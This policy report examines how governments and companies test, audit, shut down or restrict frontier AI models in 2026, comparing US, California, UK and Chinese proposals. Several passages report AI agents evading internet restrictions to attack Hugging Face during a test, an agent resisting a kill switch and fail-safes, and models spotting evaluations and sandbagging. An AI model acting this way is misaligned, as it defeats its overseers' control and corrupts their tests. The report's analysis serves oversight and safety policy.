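The federal government depends on agreements with the companies. President Trump's executive order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, led to a voluntary system that lets the government test frontier models before release. Companies get warnings from specialists with access to classified information, and the government learns about upcoming models. Companies can legally refuse, but refusing has looked riskier since the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June.

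In September, executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI joined Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord has no legal force, but consumer-protection law can apply to a company that makes a public promise and secretly breaks it.

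Britain's AI Security Institute has more experience of voluntary testing than almost any other body, and its findings on Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra are among the best public evidence on cyber risk. But it has no right to see a model. Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to the institute before releasing it, which a law firm's commentary on Mondaq describes as a first for a major model. This mattered because an earlier Mythos model had been the first to complete the institute's 32-step network attack. Under a voluntary system, officials can therefore miss the model they most want to examine, and the company does not have to explain why.

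In September the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for new AI legislation that would establish the institute in law. OpenAI has also said that Britain needs AI-specific rules with a central role for the institute. The government has hinted at a bill, but by mid-September it had not published a consultation.

### China's assessments before launch

China requires a security assessment before a company offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. A 2024 technical document lists 31 risks to test for, mostly kinds of forbidden or harmful content, and sets a minimum refusal rate of 95% for questions a model should refuse. Providers are also supposed to pay attention to models that deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological or chemical weapons, but the document sets no pass mark for these dangers.

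Chinese officials thus have an established checkpoint before release, which American officials lack, but they use it mainly for other purposes. Adding the tests for catastrophic risk that Zhang and colleagues recommend would be administratively simple, but the checkpoint would not cover models that a company uses only internally.

### What Congress and California may add

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published a month before the Hugging Face attack, proposes a federal law that would require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they follow their safety plans. The most capable models would also need an evaluation by CAISI, the federal testing centre, before public release. CAISI would recommend safeguards but could not block the release, and the company would have to publish the findings and its response.

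The plan would sensibly build up CAISI's staff and funding before giving it mandatory duties. But if CAISI missed its deadline because it lacked people or computers, the company could release the model without penalty. This is a serious loophole, because Congress could make the requirement meaningless by underfunding the agency.

The plan's section on incidents now looks too narrow. It would have made companies report critical incidents involving deployed models, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in an internal test. OpenAI has since changed its position and asked California to require companies to monitor models during training and evaluation, and to strengthen security to keep models from getting around internal controls (Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

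The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would put testing requirements into federal law. Its supporters include Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and in September the Democrat Ted Lieu called for a committee vote on it. But the president, who could veto the bill, has rejected calls for new regulation. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, objects that new rules could keep smaller rivals out, and he is "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that lobby for regulation while seeking exemptions from competition law.

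California's proposals go further. In November 2026 state officials and four outside experts published an 85-page report (summarised in Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Under its proposals, the state would set baseline safety standards and require developers to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. This would reverse SB 53's approach of holding companies to plans they write themselves. It would also revive the idea of outside checks from SB 1047, a bill Newsom vetoed in 2024 that would have required outside audits (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026).

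Licensed verifiers would turn California's standards into tests, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. They would have enough access to the models to run the tests and would give regulators their unredacted findings. The report also recommends that the state be able to order an emergency shutdown.

The deadline for reporting a critical incident would fall from 15 days to 48 hours, CalMatters reported. This change alone would have made no difference in July, because OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack a day after tracing it to its own agents. The proposal to require reports of more kinds of incident is more important. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026) describes it as extending disclosure to loss-of-control cases such as this attack, which SB 53 probably doesn't cover. If the new definition also included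 near misses, OpenAI might have had to report the forbidden internet access that one of its teams noticed in late May, six weeks before the attack.

Whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees, because companies can put pressure on people who have already left. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements meant that departing staff could lose their vested shares if they criticised the company.

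None of these recommendations is law. Legislators can introduce bills when they return to Sacramento on December 7, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on incident reporting. California's attorney general has sued OpenAI, alleging that it misled and endangered the public by developing and testing models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The case may show how far a court will hold a developer responsible for what its models do in an internal test.

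### Auditors who need their clients' goodwill

An auditor hired by a developer may hesitate to write a report that could lose it the next contract. Bauer-Kahan says evaluators have told her they have to be careful because they want the companies to let them back in (Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026)). Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. METR's investigators felt a similar pressure after the Hugging Face attack, although OpenAI wasn't paying them. The pressure comes from the need for access as well as from money, so SB 813's ban on payments that depend on results removes only part of it.

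Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares the arrangement with bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop around for the agency that would rate them highest. She wants companies and governments to pay into a common fund for evaluators, an idea that Anthropic supports. New York will finance its oversight office in a similar way from January 2027. With a common fund, an auditor's income doesn't depend on pleasing one company, but a company could still choose which auditor to let in.

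State assignment would take that choice away from the developer, which would pay a standard fee while a state agency picked one of the licensed verifiers. A verifier that wrote a harsh report would remain eligible for the next assignment. California's November report advises the state to consider this, along with revoking the licences of auditors who lack independence or skill. Experience with bond ratings suggests that state assignment may be hard to carry out. In 2010 Congress told the Securities and Exchange Commission to study a system for assigning rating agencies, and the commission never adopted one.

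A shortage of qualified people limits every version of outside auditing. Three contributors to the Carnegie study have since gone to work for Anthropic, OpenAI or California's Office of Emergency Services. One of them, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, is now Anthropic's chief global affairs officer and welcomed the November report on the company's behalf. Such moves are common in a small field and don't show that anyone's judgement was biased. But a state that excluded everyone with ties to the big developers might have hardly any auditors left.

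More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September that offers a partial solution. They want companies to give several evaluation groups the same access as the company's own safety staff, and to let each group alone decide what to publish. If one group's report is much more favourable than the others, readers can ask why. Siegel-Singh likewise argues that evaluators should share their results so that others can judge the quality of the work.

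Compulsory audits have a drawback even when the auditor is independent. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy the law. Bauer-Kahan worries more about voluntary tests that companies stage to reassure the public, and thinks strong legal requirements can prevent them. Staged tests are the more serious problem, because officials would learn something from even minimum compliance with a demanding state standard but might learn nothing from full compliance with a vague plan.

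### What can an auditor measure?

Evaluators can test for misuse by comparing what people achieve with and without a model, but for loss of control they have only laboratory results that may not hold in the real world. A verifier could report that a model completed 60% of a set of replication tasks, but could not convert that figure into a probability of escape. SB 53 requires developers to describe the thresholds at which they consider a model dangerous, so each company currently has to set its own thresholds from this weak evidence.

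Audits are still useful, because an auditor can check precautions without measuring how likely a disaster is. They could ask, for example, whether the test computers really had no route to the internet, whether monitoring was on, who received the alerts and how quickly they acted. An inspection like this at OpenAI in June would have had a good chance of finding problems, such as the lack of monitoring of the models' written reasoning.

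However, an auditor who only compares a company's conduct with the company's own plan can miss the same problems. If the plan doesn't mention monitoring during internal tests, the company can leave monitoring off without violating the plan. This gap is the best argument for state standards, which could require monitoring and isolation for every powerful agent while scientists work on better measures of risk.

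Auditors also need to look at people and incentives. Guidelines by O'Shaughnessy and his colleagues advise them to examine what a company rewards, because a team whose bonuses depend on a launch date may treat a warning as an obstacle. The guidelines also list the kinds of expertise a full assessment needs, from cybersecurity to mental health, which few organisations have in-house.

### Models that recognise a test

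Tests are useful only if a model behaves in them as it would elsewhere. Models learn from text that includes descriptions of AI evaluations. Tests also often contain clues, such as invented company names or a suspiciously easy chance to misbehave. If a model recognises these clues, it may act more cautiously than it would in real use. It may also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills, which researchers call sandbagging.

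*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measured the first part of this problem, whether models can tell tests from real use. The researchers showed models 1,000 prompts and conversation transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. Given one of each, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would give the test the higher probability about 83% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the human comparison group reached 92%. The experiment shows that models can tell the difference, but not that they change their behaviour because of it.

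Anthropic found some evidence that models behave better when they suspect they are being tested. In 2025, its researchers identified activity inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 linked to this suspicion and suppressed it. In some of these experiments, the model then misbehaved somewhat more often. An auditor needs access to the inside of a model to run this kind of test. One who can only send questions and read answers, as a customer does, would have to accept good behaviour at face value.

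Verifiers can also watch models at work instead of staging tests. In September, Newsom asked his advisers to consider placing an independent verification organisation inside each frontier laboratory, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). The organisation's staff could read the records of agents doing ordinary tasks, such as writing code or managing servers, where a model is less likely to detect signs of a test. They could also compare those records with formal test results and treat a large difference as a warning.

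On-site verifiers would see trade secrets and perhaps have access to model weights, which creates another opportunity for theft. California can suspend a verification organisation for lapses in cybersecurity, but that would not recover weights already copied. Running the tests on the developer's own computers would be safer, because the weights would stay in place and the company would record every query. Verifiers would then need a legal guarantee that the company cannot use that record to prepare its model for the next test.

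## Can a government order a dangerous AI system to be switched off?

No American statute clearly lets an official order a dangerous AI system switched off. In June 2026 the US government took two Anthropic models off the market within hours, but it relied on export law that may not have applied. Two bills in Congress, a draft law that Anthropic has circulated there, and recommendations from California would each create a power to order shutdowns, which the press calls a kill switch, but none of them was law in early December 2026.

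### What switching off involves

A frontier model has no single off switch because many copies of it run on thousands of chips, often in data centres that belong to another company. The quickest step is to disable the accounts and digital keys that customers use to reach the model, but the developer's own staff and agents could still run it. To stop them too, the developer has to end inference (running the trained model to produce answers) by shutting down every server that has the model loaded.

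Agents need separate attention because switching off the model may not stop programs they have started elsewhere. For example, an agent with a customer's password could have scheduled a job to run every night on the customer's computers. That job would continue until someone found it, cancelled it and changed the password. If a model is still in training, the developer would also have to halt the training run and save the unfinished model.

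When a developer rents its computers, the cloud provider can suspend the account or disconnect the servers, even if the developer refuses to act. But the provider may not know which servers run the dangerous model, so it could cut off harmless work too unless the developer has labelled the machines in advance.

Two bills in the U.S. House of Representatives cover different parts of stopping an AI system. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require companies to be able to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down, but it does not mention training. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the government order a developer to suspend a model's development, release or internal use. The order would also bind anyone who knew of it and acted in concert with the developer, which would probably include a cloud provider that kept running the model.

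Neither bill requires a company to delete its model. Under the Kill Switch Act, a company that receives an order would have to preserve the model's weights and the records of what the system did, so that investigators could examine them and the company could restart the model later. The company would still have to guard the weights against theft.

### Who decides, and on what evidence

Democratic Representative Ted Lieu and Republican Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced the Kill Switch Act on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, had also not become law.

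The text of Anthropic's draft is known mainly through Politico, which obtained a copy in October. California's proposal comes from the state's November report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*.

| Design | Trigger | Who decides | When it takes effect | Court review | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kill Switch Act | A listed incident has occurred, such as loss of control | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence | On the secretary's order | Afterwards, in a federal appeals court | $20 million a day for defying an order |
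| FRONTIER Act | Imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary of Commerce | When the developer receives the order | Only after a final order, except for constitutional claims | $10 million a day; up to 10 years in prison for wilful violations |
| Anthropic's draft | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | When the judge orders it | Before any suspension | Not reported |
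| California's proposal | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control | State officials | Immediately | Afterwards; a court can pause the order | Not reported |

Homeland Security could act under the Kill Switch Act only after an incident listed in the bill "has occurred". If tests showed that a model could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, the department would still have to wait for the model to cause a listed incident. These incidents need not be catastrophic. Hiding an action from a monitoring system would qualify even if nobody was hurt. Unintended conduct would also qualify if it killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage.

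The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department act before any harm occurs, but only against a present or impending risk that meets the casualty or damage threshold in California's SB 53. An independent verifier that found such a risk would have to refer it to Commerce within 72 hours, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

Anthropic's draft has the same 72-hour rule and similar numbers, but a narrower list of causes. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* lists biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's control, but not the chemical and nuclear weapons that the FRONTIER Act includes. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act.

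California's trigger is the broadest of the forward-looking triggers, because a serious risk of losing human control is enough by itself to justify an order. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and withdraw the order once the danger passes, UA.News reported. The state's Office of Emergency Services would then investigate what went wrong. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the power is meant for cases when a company refuses to contain its own system.

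Fines alone might not make a company obey. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about $55 million a day, so if an order stopped all its models, paying the Kill Switch Act's fine of $20 million a day would cost less than complying. The FRONTIER Act's daily fine is lower, but under that act executives who wilfully disobeyed could go to prison, and a court would have to order compliance once the government proved a violation. Those two provisions would probably do more than either act's fine to deter companies from disobeying.

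### Testing the switch before an emergency

A company may discover during an emergency that its off switch doesn't work. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* mentions an OpenAI agent that failed to respond to a kill switch and got past several fail-safes before someone stopped it manually. A shutdown can also fail for ordinary reasons. Data-centre software often replaces failed servers automatically, so it might restart a model that an engineer has just shut down, or the only employee with the right password might be unreachable.

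A realistic test would start a group of agents in an isolated copy of the company's systems and order a shutdown without warning the staff. Testers would measure how long the last process took to stop, then check that nothing restarted and that the records survived. In a harder version, the shutdown would prevent the agents from finishing a task, so testers could see whether they interfered. The shutdown controls should be on machines the model cannot reach. The company would need to repeat the test after major changes, because a new tool or data centre can create a route that the old procedure misses.

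The Kill Switch Act would require companies to "maintain a technical capability" to shut down AI systems, but it would not require drills. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of the Department of Homeland Security, would publish voluntary shutdown standards. The department would have to verify compliance only after an order, when a failure could already be causing harm.

California's proposal is stronger here because developers would have to show in advance that they can shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom describes this as a requirement for "verified risk-containment protocols". The proposal reverses his position from 2024, when he vetoed a bill that would have required a kill switch, as CalMatters reported.

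### Would the Kill Switch Act have covered the Hugging Face attack?

Suppose the act had been in force when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* identifies the models involved as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released.

Homeland Security would first have to decide whether the models were "covered technology", meaning that the computing used to develop them would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. Both very likely were. A model can meet the definition without being on sale.

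OpenAI would also have to be a "covered entity", which means it must operate covered technology, offer "such technology" to third parties and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. If "such technology" means each model separately, the unreleased model is not covered, because OpenAI had not offered it to anyone. Nor is GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out in 2026 and so could not have earned anything in 2025. On this reading, every new model would be exempt until the year after its release. If the phrase means covered technology in general, OpenAI easily qualifies, since its 2025 sales were many times $500 million, and the unreleased model is covered as well. The second reading fits the bill's purpose much better, but the wording would let a company argue for the first.

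The last requirement is that a "covered incident" took place. The attack fits the bill's description of a loss-of-control scenario fairly well, because the agents pursued a goal that OpenAI did not intend and got around the restrictions on their internet access. But the incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and these agents were taking a structured test. The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left by the time they reached Hugging Face. OpenAI could answer that "other structured testing" has no such condition and that the agents were still trying to pass their test. The government's argument makes more sense as policy, since Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in any test, but a court could accept either argument.

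Even if the act applied, an order would have come late. OpenAI did not trace the attack to its agents until a week after most of the activity had ended, and would then have had 15 days to report it. Homeland Security could still have ordered limits on further tests. The duty to maintain a working shutdown capability might have helped more, but only if OpenAI had recognised the earlier warning signs and used that capability.

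Congress could fix the main problem by ending a test's exemption as soon as the test affects a computer whose owner has not agreed to take part. The FRONTIER Act has no exemption for tests, but Commerce would have had to show that the agents posed an imminent risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage, which would have been difficult for an attack that hurt no one. California's trigger fits the case best.

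### Wrongful and political shutdowns

An official with this power could use it to punish a company the president dislikes or to help a competitor. Anthropic's history with the Trump administration makes this a realistic worry. The Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after it reportedly refused to change safety settings on models for the military, and a federal court blocked the designation, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The Commerce Department then issued the June export order without giving specific details of the danger.

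Supporters of a statute reply that officials already use improvised powers, and that a law could require them to give evidence and reasons. Under the FRONTIER Act, a final order would need written findings of fact, would lapse after 90 days unless Commerce made new findings, and would have to be published, though Commerce could remove sensitive details. The Act would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. However, an official could avoid that limit by giving another reason, such as foreign espionage.

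The bill protects developers least at the start. Commerce can issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement, without a technical assessment and, in an urgent case, without warning. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing within the department, which must rule within 30 days of the request. The order can last up to 45 days. During that time a court can hear a claim that the law is unconstitutional, but not a claim that Commerce got the facts wrong. If the order lapses and Commerce never issues a final one, no court can ever review those facts. The 18-day suspension in June would have fitted within the 45 days.

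The Kill Switch Act is riskier in other ways, because its definition of loss of control is broad and its orders have no expiry date. A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider an order, which would stay in force in the meantime. If the department did not answer within five days, the request would fail automatically. The company would have 60 days from the order to go to the appeals court, and the bill doesn't stop that court from pausing the order. Congress could improve the bill by adding an expiry date for orders and a requirement to publish the reasons for them.

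### Hospitals and others who depend on the system

A shutdown could hurt people who have done nothing wrong. For example, a hospital might use a model to turn doctors' dictation into patient records and to check prescriptions for dangerous combinations. If the model stopped without warning mid-shift, staff might miss an error it would have caught. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the same concern about businesses that build their operations on one model.

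The best reply is that an order need not switch everything off. The Kill Switch Act would require Homeland Security, when writing its rules, to consider measures such as slowing the system, disabling one ability, or moving customers to a backup or an earlier version. The department would also have to consider the danger to critical infrastructure. If the threat came from agents attacking other networks, officials could stop the model from running code without interrupting the hospital's dictation service. The FRONTIER Act likewise allows orders limited to particular users, purposes or channels.

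Partial measures take longer to design and may fail if officials have misunderstood how the system is causing harm. An earlier version of the system may also share the flaw that prompted the order. Hospitals would therefore still need the fallback procedures they use during a cyberattack, and regulators could require essential services to have such procedures now, whether or not Congress passes a shutdown law.

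### Waiting for a judge

Anthropic's draft goes furthest to prevent government abuse, because even after finding an imminent risk, Commerce could not suspend a model without persuading a judge of the federal district court in Washington. BusinessToday's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that no other federal agency could halt a model's development, release or internal use under the draft. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this design after the June suspension, though the same protection would cover its rivals.

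The objection is that software can spread faster than lawyers can prepare a case. Most of the activity in the Hugging Face attack took place over about three days. Federal judges can issue a temporary order the same day, and in urgent cases they can do so without hearing from the other side. But a judge would have to assess unfamiliar technical evidence, some of it classified, and might reasonably want to hear from the developer first.

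California's design handles this better because officials could stop the system at once and the developer could immediately ask a court to pause the order. A federal law could go further by making every emergency order expire after a few days unless a judge extended it. A mistaken shutdown would then last a few days instead of up to 45, and the government would not have to wait for a court while an AI agent was attacking other networks. This combination seems better than any of the four proposals as written.

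### Copies, open weights and the British refusal

A shutdown order has little effect on weights that other people already hold. The FRONTIER Act tries to limit this problem by applying an order to modified versions of the model and to later models trained largely on its outputs. But someone who had already downloaded the weights and runs them independently is not acting in concert with the developer, so the order wouldn't bind them. A foreign company could ignore the order unless it needed American customers or computers. The Kill Switch Act wouldn't cover a developer that publishes its weights and earns less than $500 million from selling access. An order to the developer also wouldn't stop copies that a model had already made of itself on other people's computers.

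This is a good argument against relying on shutdown orders, but a weak argument against having the power to issue them, because the strongest models have usually been closed. An order can still work while the developers of those models and a few cloud companies control every copy.

The British government has rejected a shutdown power. In May 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would have let ministers switch off data centres or AI systems posing a catastrophic risk. Data-centre operators would have had to install shutdown equipment and hold regular emergency exercises, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. They would have received as much notice as possible and could have challenged a decision in the High Court. In September the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones proposed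 a similar last-resort power in the House of Lords, arguing that ministers "currently lack clear statutory power" to order an emergency shutdown.

The UK government rejected the call for a "kill switch" on September 11. LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026) quotes the government's statement that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models there would not prevent people from developing or misusing them elsewhere. The government said companies are responsible for making their products safe, and pointed to the AI Security Institute's research and the bill's other defences for data centres and public services. Officials were still considering narrower measures.

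The government is right about models that run abroad, as most leading ones do. But its statement does not address the case for controlling computers in Britain, which was the purpose of Sobel's amendment. If agents were attacking hospitals from a data centre near London, disconnecting it could help even if the same model remained available in California. A law firm's commentary on Mondaq goes further, arguing that a kill switch can only work with international agreement. Removing a model worldwide would require such an agreement, but a country can disconnect a data centre on its own territory without one.

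Britain also depends on other countries' decisions. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports the argument that British firms must also reduce their reliance on foreign technology. The June suspension supports this argument, because a British shutdown power would not have restored access to Anthropic's models, but a second supplier or a model running on customers' own computers could have kept British firms working.

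## Should governments slow, cap or ban the most advanced AI development?

In autumn 2026, politicians in Washington and London, officials in California and the head of Anthropic proposed limits on developing new AI models, as distinct from orders to shut down existing ones. The mildest proposal would require companies to disclose how much computing power they use to automate their research. The most severe would make it a crime, punishable by up to life in prison, to develop superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. None had become law by early December 2026.

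| Proposal | What developers would have to do | Who proposed it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Report the computing they use for automated AI research | California officials | Recommendation |
| Cap | Keep recursive self-improvement within limits set by the state | California officials | Recommendation |
| Slowdown | Pass safety checks, and possibly wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Outline for a law |
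| Moratorium | Stop advanced development until the US has safety rules | Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar | Announced in September, with little prospect of passing |
| Ban | Never develop superintelligence | Sanders and Casar; in Britain, Alex Sobel MP | The British government opposes Sobel's bill |

### Why self-improvement is the main concern

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems designing and building more capable successors with little or no human input. Better AI systems do research faster, which produces still better systems. In an "intelligence explosion", this loop would compress years of progress into months or less. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, examine this possibility in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Anthropic reports that in August 2026 AI completed 26% of the company's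 research work with only broad human supervision, up from 1% in March.

Whether the loop speeds up depends partly on whether the growing supply of AI researchers outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Economists express this balance as a number, r. After full automation, progress would slow if r were below 1, stay steady at 1 and accelerate above 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, it would become ten times as fast within about 18 months.

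Researchers' need for computing power to test their ideas may well be another obstacle to an intelligence explosion. The limited evidence suggests that software advances alone could not cause one if those experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody outside the companies has the data to tell whether they must. Training runs can also take three months or more.

### Disclosing how much research AI does

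This lack of data is the best argument for disclosure. California's November report recommends that companies disclose how much computing power they devote to automated research, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. For example, a company might report that agents designing and testing new models used 20% of its chips last quarter, up from 5% a year earlier. Officials would then know to ask who was supervising those agents.

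Figures on computing alone could mislead governments, since a more efficient agent does more research on fewer chips. Chan and colleagues would therefore also ask companies for the share of research contributions that AI produces, their procedure for approving wider internal use of AI, and incident reports. They find that existing reporting laws either cover internal research poorly or don't specify which figures to report. Disclosure doesn't prevent anything, and companies would want to keep the figures from competitors, but it costs little and would help governments decide whether stricter measures are necessary.

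### Capping self-improvement

California's report also proposes letting officials cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). To set a cap, officials would have to decide what to measure.

Governments could limit the share of a company's computing that runs automated research, and check compliance against data-centre records. This is the simplest cap, but efficient agents would weaken it by doing more research with the same computing. Governments could instead limit autonomy by requiring a person to approve each stage of the research. That addresses the danger more directly, but an engineer who approves a hundred proposals an hour isn't really supervising the work. Chan and colleagues suggest limiting how much a model's capabilities may increase within a given period, which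 would need a measure of capability that companies cannot easily game. They also suggest running some automated research on networks with no outside connection, which would make sense under any of these caps.

Ro Khanna, who represents part of Silicon Valley in Congress, wants to ban self-improving AI and hold companies liable for illegal acts by their systems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers urge criminal penalties, emergency legislation to rein in unchecked AI* (2026). A ban would need an even clearer definition of self-improving AI than a cap would, because programmers at every large developer already use AI to write code.

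### Slowing down together

On September 12, 2026, Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development so that safety work could keep up. He warned that within a year an incident like the Hugging Face attack could end with AI "taking over the entire internet". The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed that development should slow, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. Some of the pressure came from employees. Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic that month, publicly warning that the industry was gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

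Amodei's second essay, published on November 30, outlined a law. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) lists the proposal's main elements: risk assessments before companies train a model or use it internally, independent tests with government power to block unsafe models, evaluators inside the companies, and safety thresholds companies must meet before going further. He also suggested the 60- to 90-day wait. Anthropic says it has already delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

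Requiring a 90-day wait between generations would slow an intelligence explosion far more than it would slow today's development. Suppose a company builds a new generation every 120 days, or about three a year. If it could do no other useful work on the successor during the wait, each generation would take 210 days, and it would build fewer than two a year. If automation cut the building time to one week, the company could build 52 generations a year without the wait, but fewer than four with it. However, the rule wouldn't limit how much more capable each generation could be.

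Competition law makes it harder for companies to agree to slow down. If Anthropic, Google and OpenAI agreed not to start large training runs before next summer, customers would wait longer for better products. US antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell, and a safety motive might not protect them. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's defence that price competition would lead to unsafe construction.

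An antitrust waiver would remove this obstacle. The Justice Department can tell companies that it doesn't intend to challenge an agreement, but customers or rivals could still sue. Congress could pass an exemption, or the government could try to use the one in the Defense Production Act, which covers certain voluntary agreements made for national defence. A safe waiver would cover only the timing of training runs and the conditions for restarting them, not prices, wages or customers, and officials would attend the meetings. The chair of the Federal Trade Commission is suspicious of AI companies that seek such exemptions. A law that imposes the same wait on every developer avoids the problem, because the companies don't have to agree on anything.

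### A moratorium until rules exist

Sanders and Casar announced their proposal on September 3. It would permanently ban superintelligence and halt advanced AI development more generally until the United States has safety regulations, according to a law firm's commentary on Mondaq (2026). Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years, which Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* (2026) compares with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

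It is hard to decide when a moratorium of this kind should end. Development would stay frozen until Congress agreed on rules, even if researchers found the danger smaller than they had feared. Supporters could answer that the freeze would give companies a strong reason to help pass the rules, whereas now they lose nothing when a bill stalls. If the freeze had a fixed end date and Congress had to vote to extend it, companies would still feel some of that pressure, but a deadlock could not prolong the freeze.

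Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are large and that companies can build it safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Casar replied that humanity must ban AI that is too powerful to control. They disagree mainly about whether anyone can tell in time that a system has become uncontrollable, since Amodei's plan depends on tests to reveal this.

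### Two ways to define superintelligence

The British and American proposals use different definitions of the AI systems they would ban. Sobel's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the non-profit ControlAI drafted, focuses on outcomes and covers any system that can seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The American proposal is based on capability. According to the summary quoted by WLRN, it covers systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", as well as systems capable of dominating humans.

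These definitions would cover different systems. An AI that could disable every police network in Britain but couldn't write a decent essay would be illegal under the British bill and might be legal under the first part of the American definition. A system that matched the best human scientists but couldn't defeat the authorities might be legal in Britain and illegal in the United States.

A developer couldn't be sure of complying with either definition before training a model. The British one would require it to predict whether the finished system could defeat the police or the army, which nobody can safely test. The American one would let it compare the model with people, but it would need to know which people and which tasks. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems sometimes beat experts at predicting which research ideas will work, while GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that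 experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. A ban on models that equal humans at everything might take effect only after a model is already dangerous, while a ban on models that equal an average person at most written tasks could cover models already on sale.

To address this problem, the British bill would also regulate steps on the way to superintelligence. A May 2026 draft, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, lists four "precursor skills": breaking into computer systems, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology, in each case without meaningful human direction. Ministers would have to prescribe precautions against "material improvements" in these skills, and could specify tests for measuring them. Checking a model against published tests would be much more practical for a developer than guessing whether the model could defeat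 an army.

But this makes the ban much broader than its name suggests. Under the draft, deliberately making a model materially better at independent hacking counts as facilitating superintelligence, even if the purpose is beneficial. A London security firm that trained an agent to find weaknesses in its clients' networks could therefore be committing a crime. The draft also bans automated AI research unless a person specifies or approves the objectives and methods before each important stage. Some of the work that Anthropic's models do with only high-level supervision could be illegal if done in Britain.

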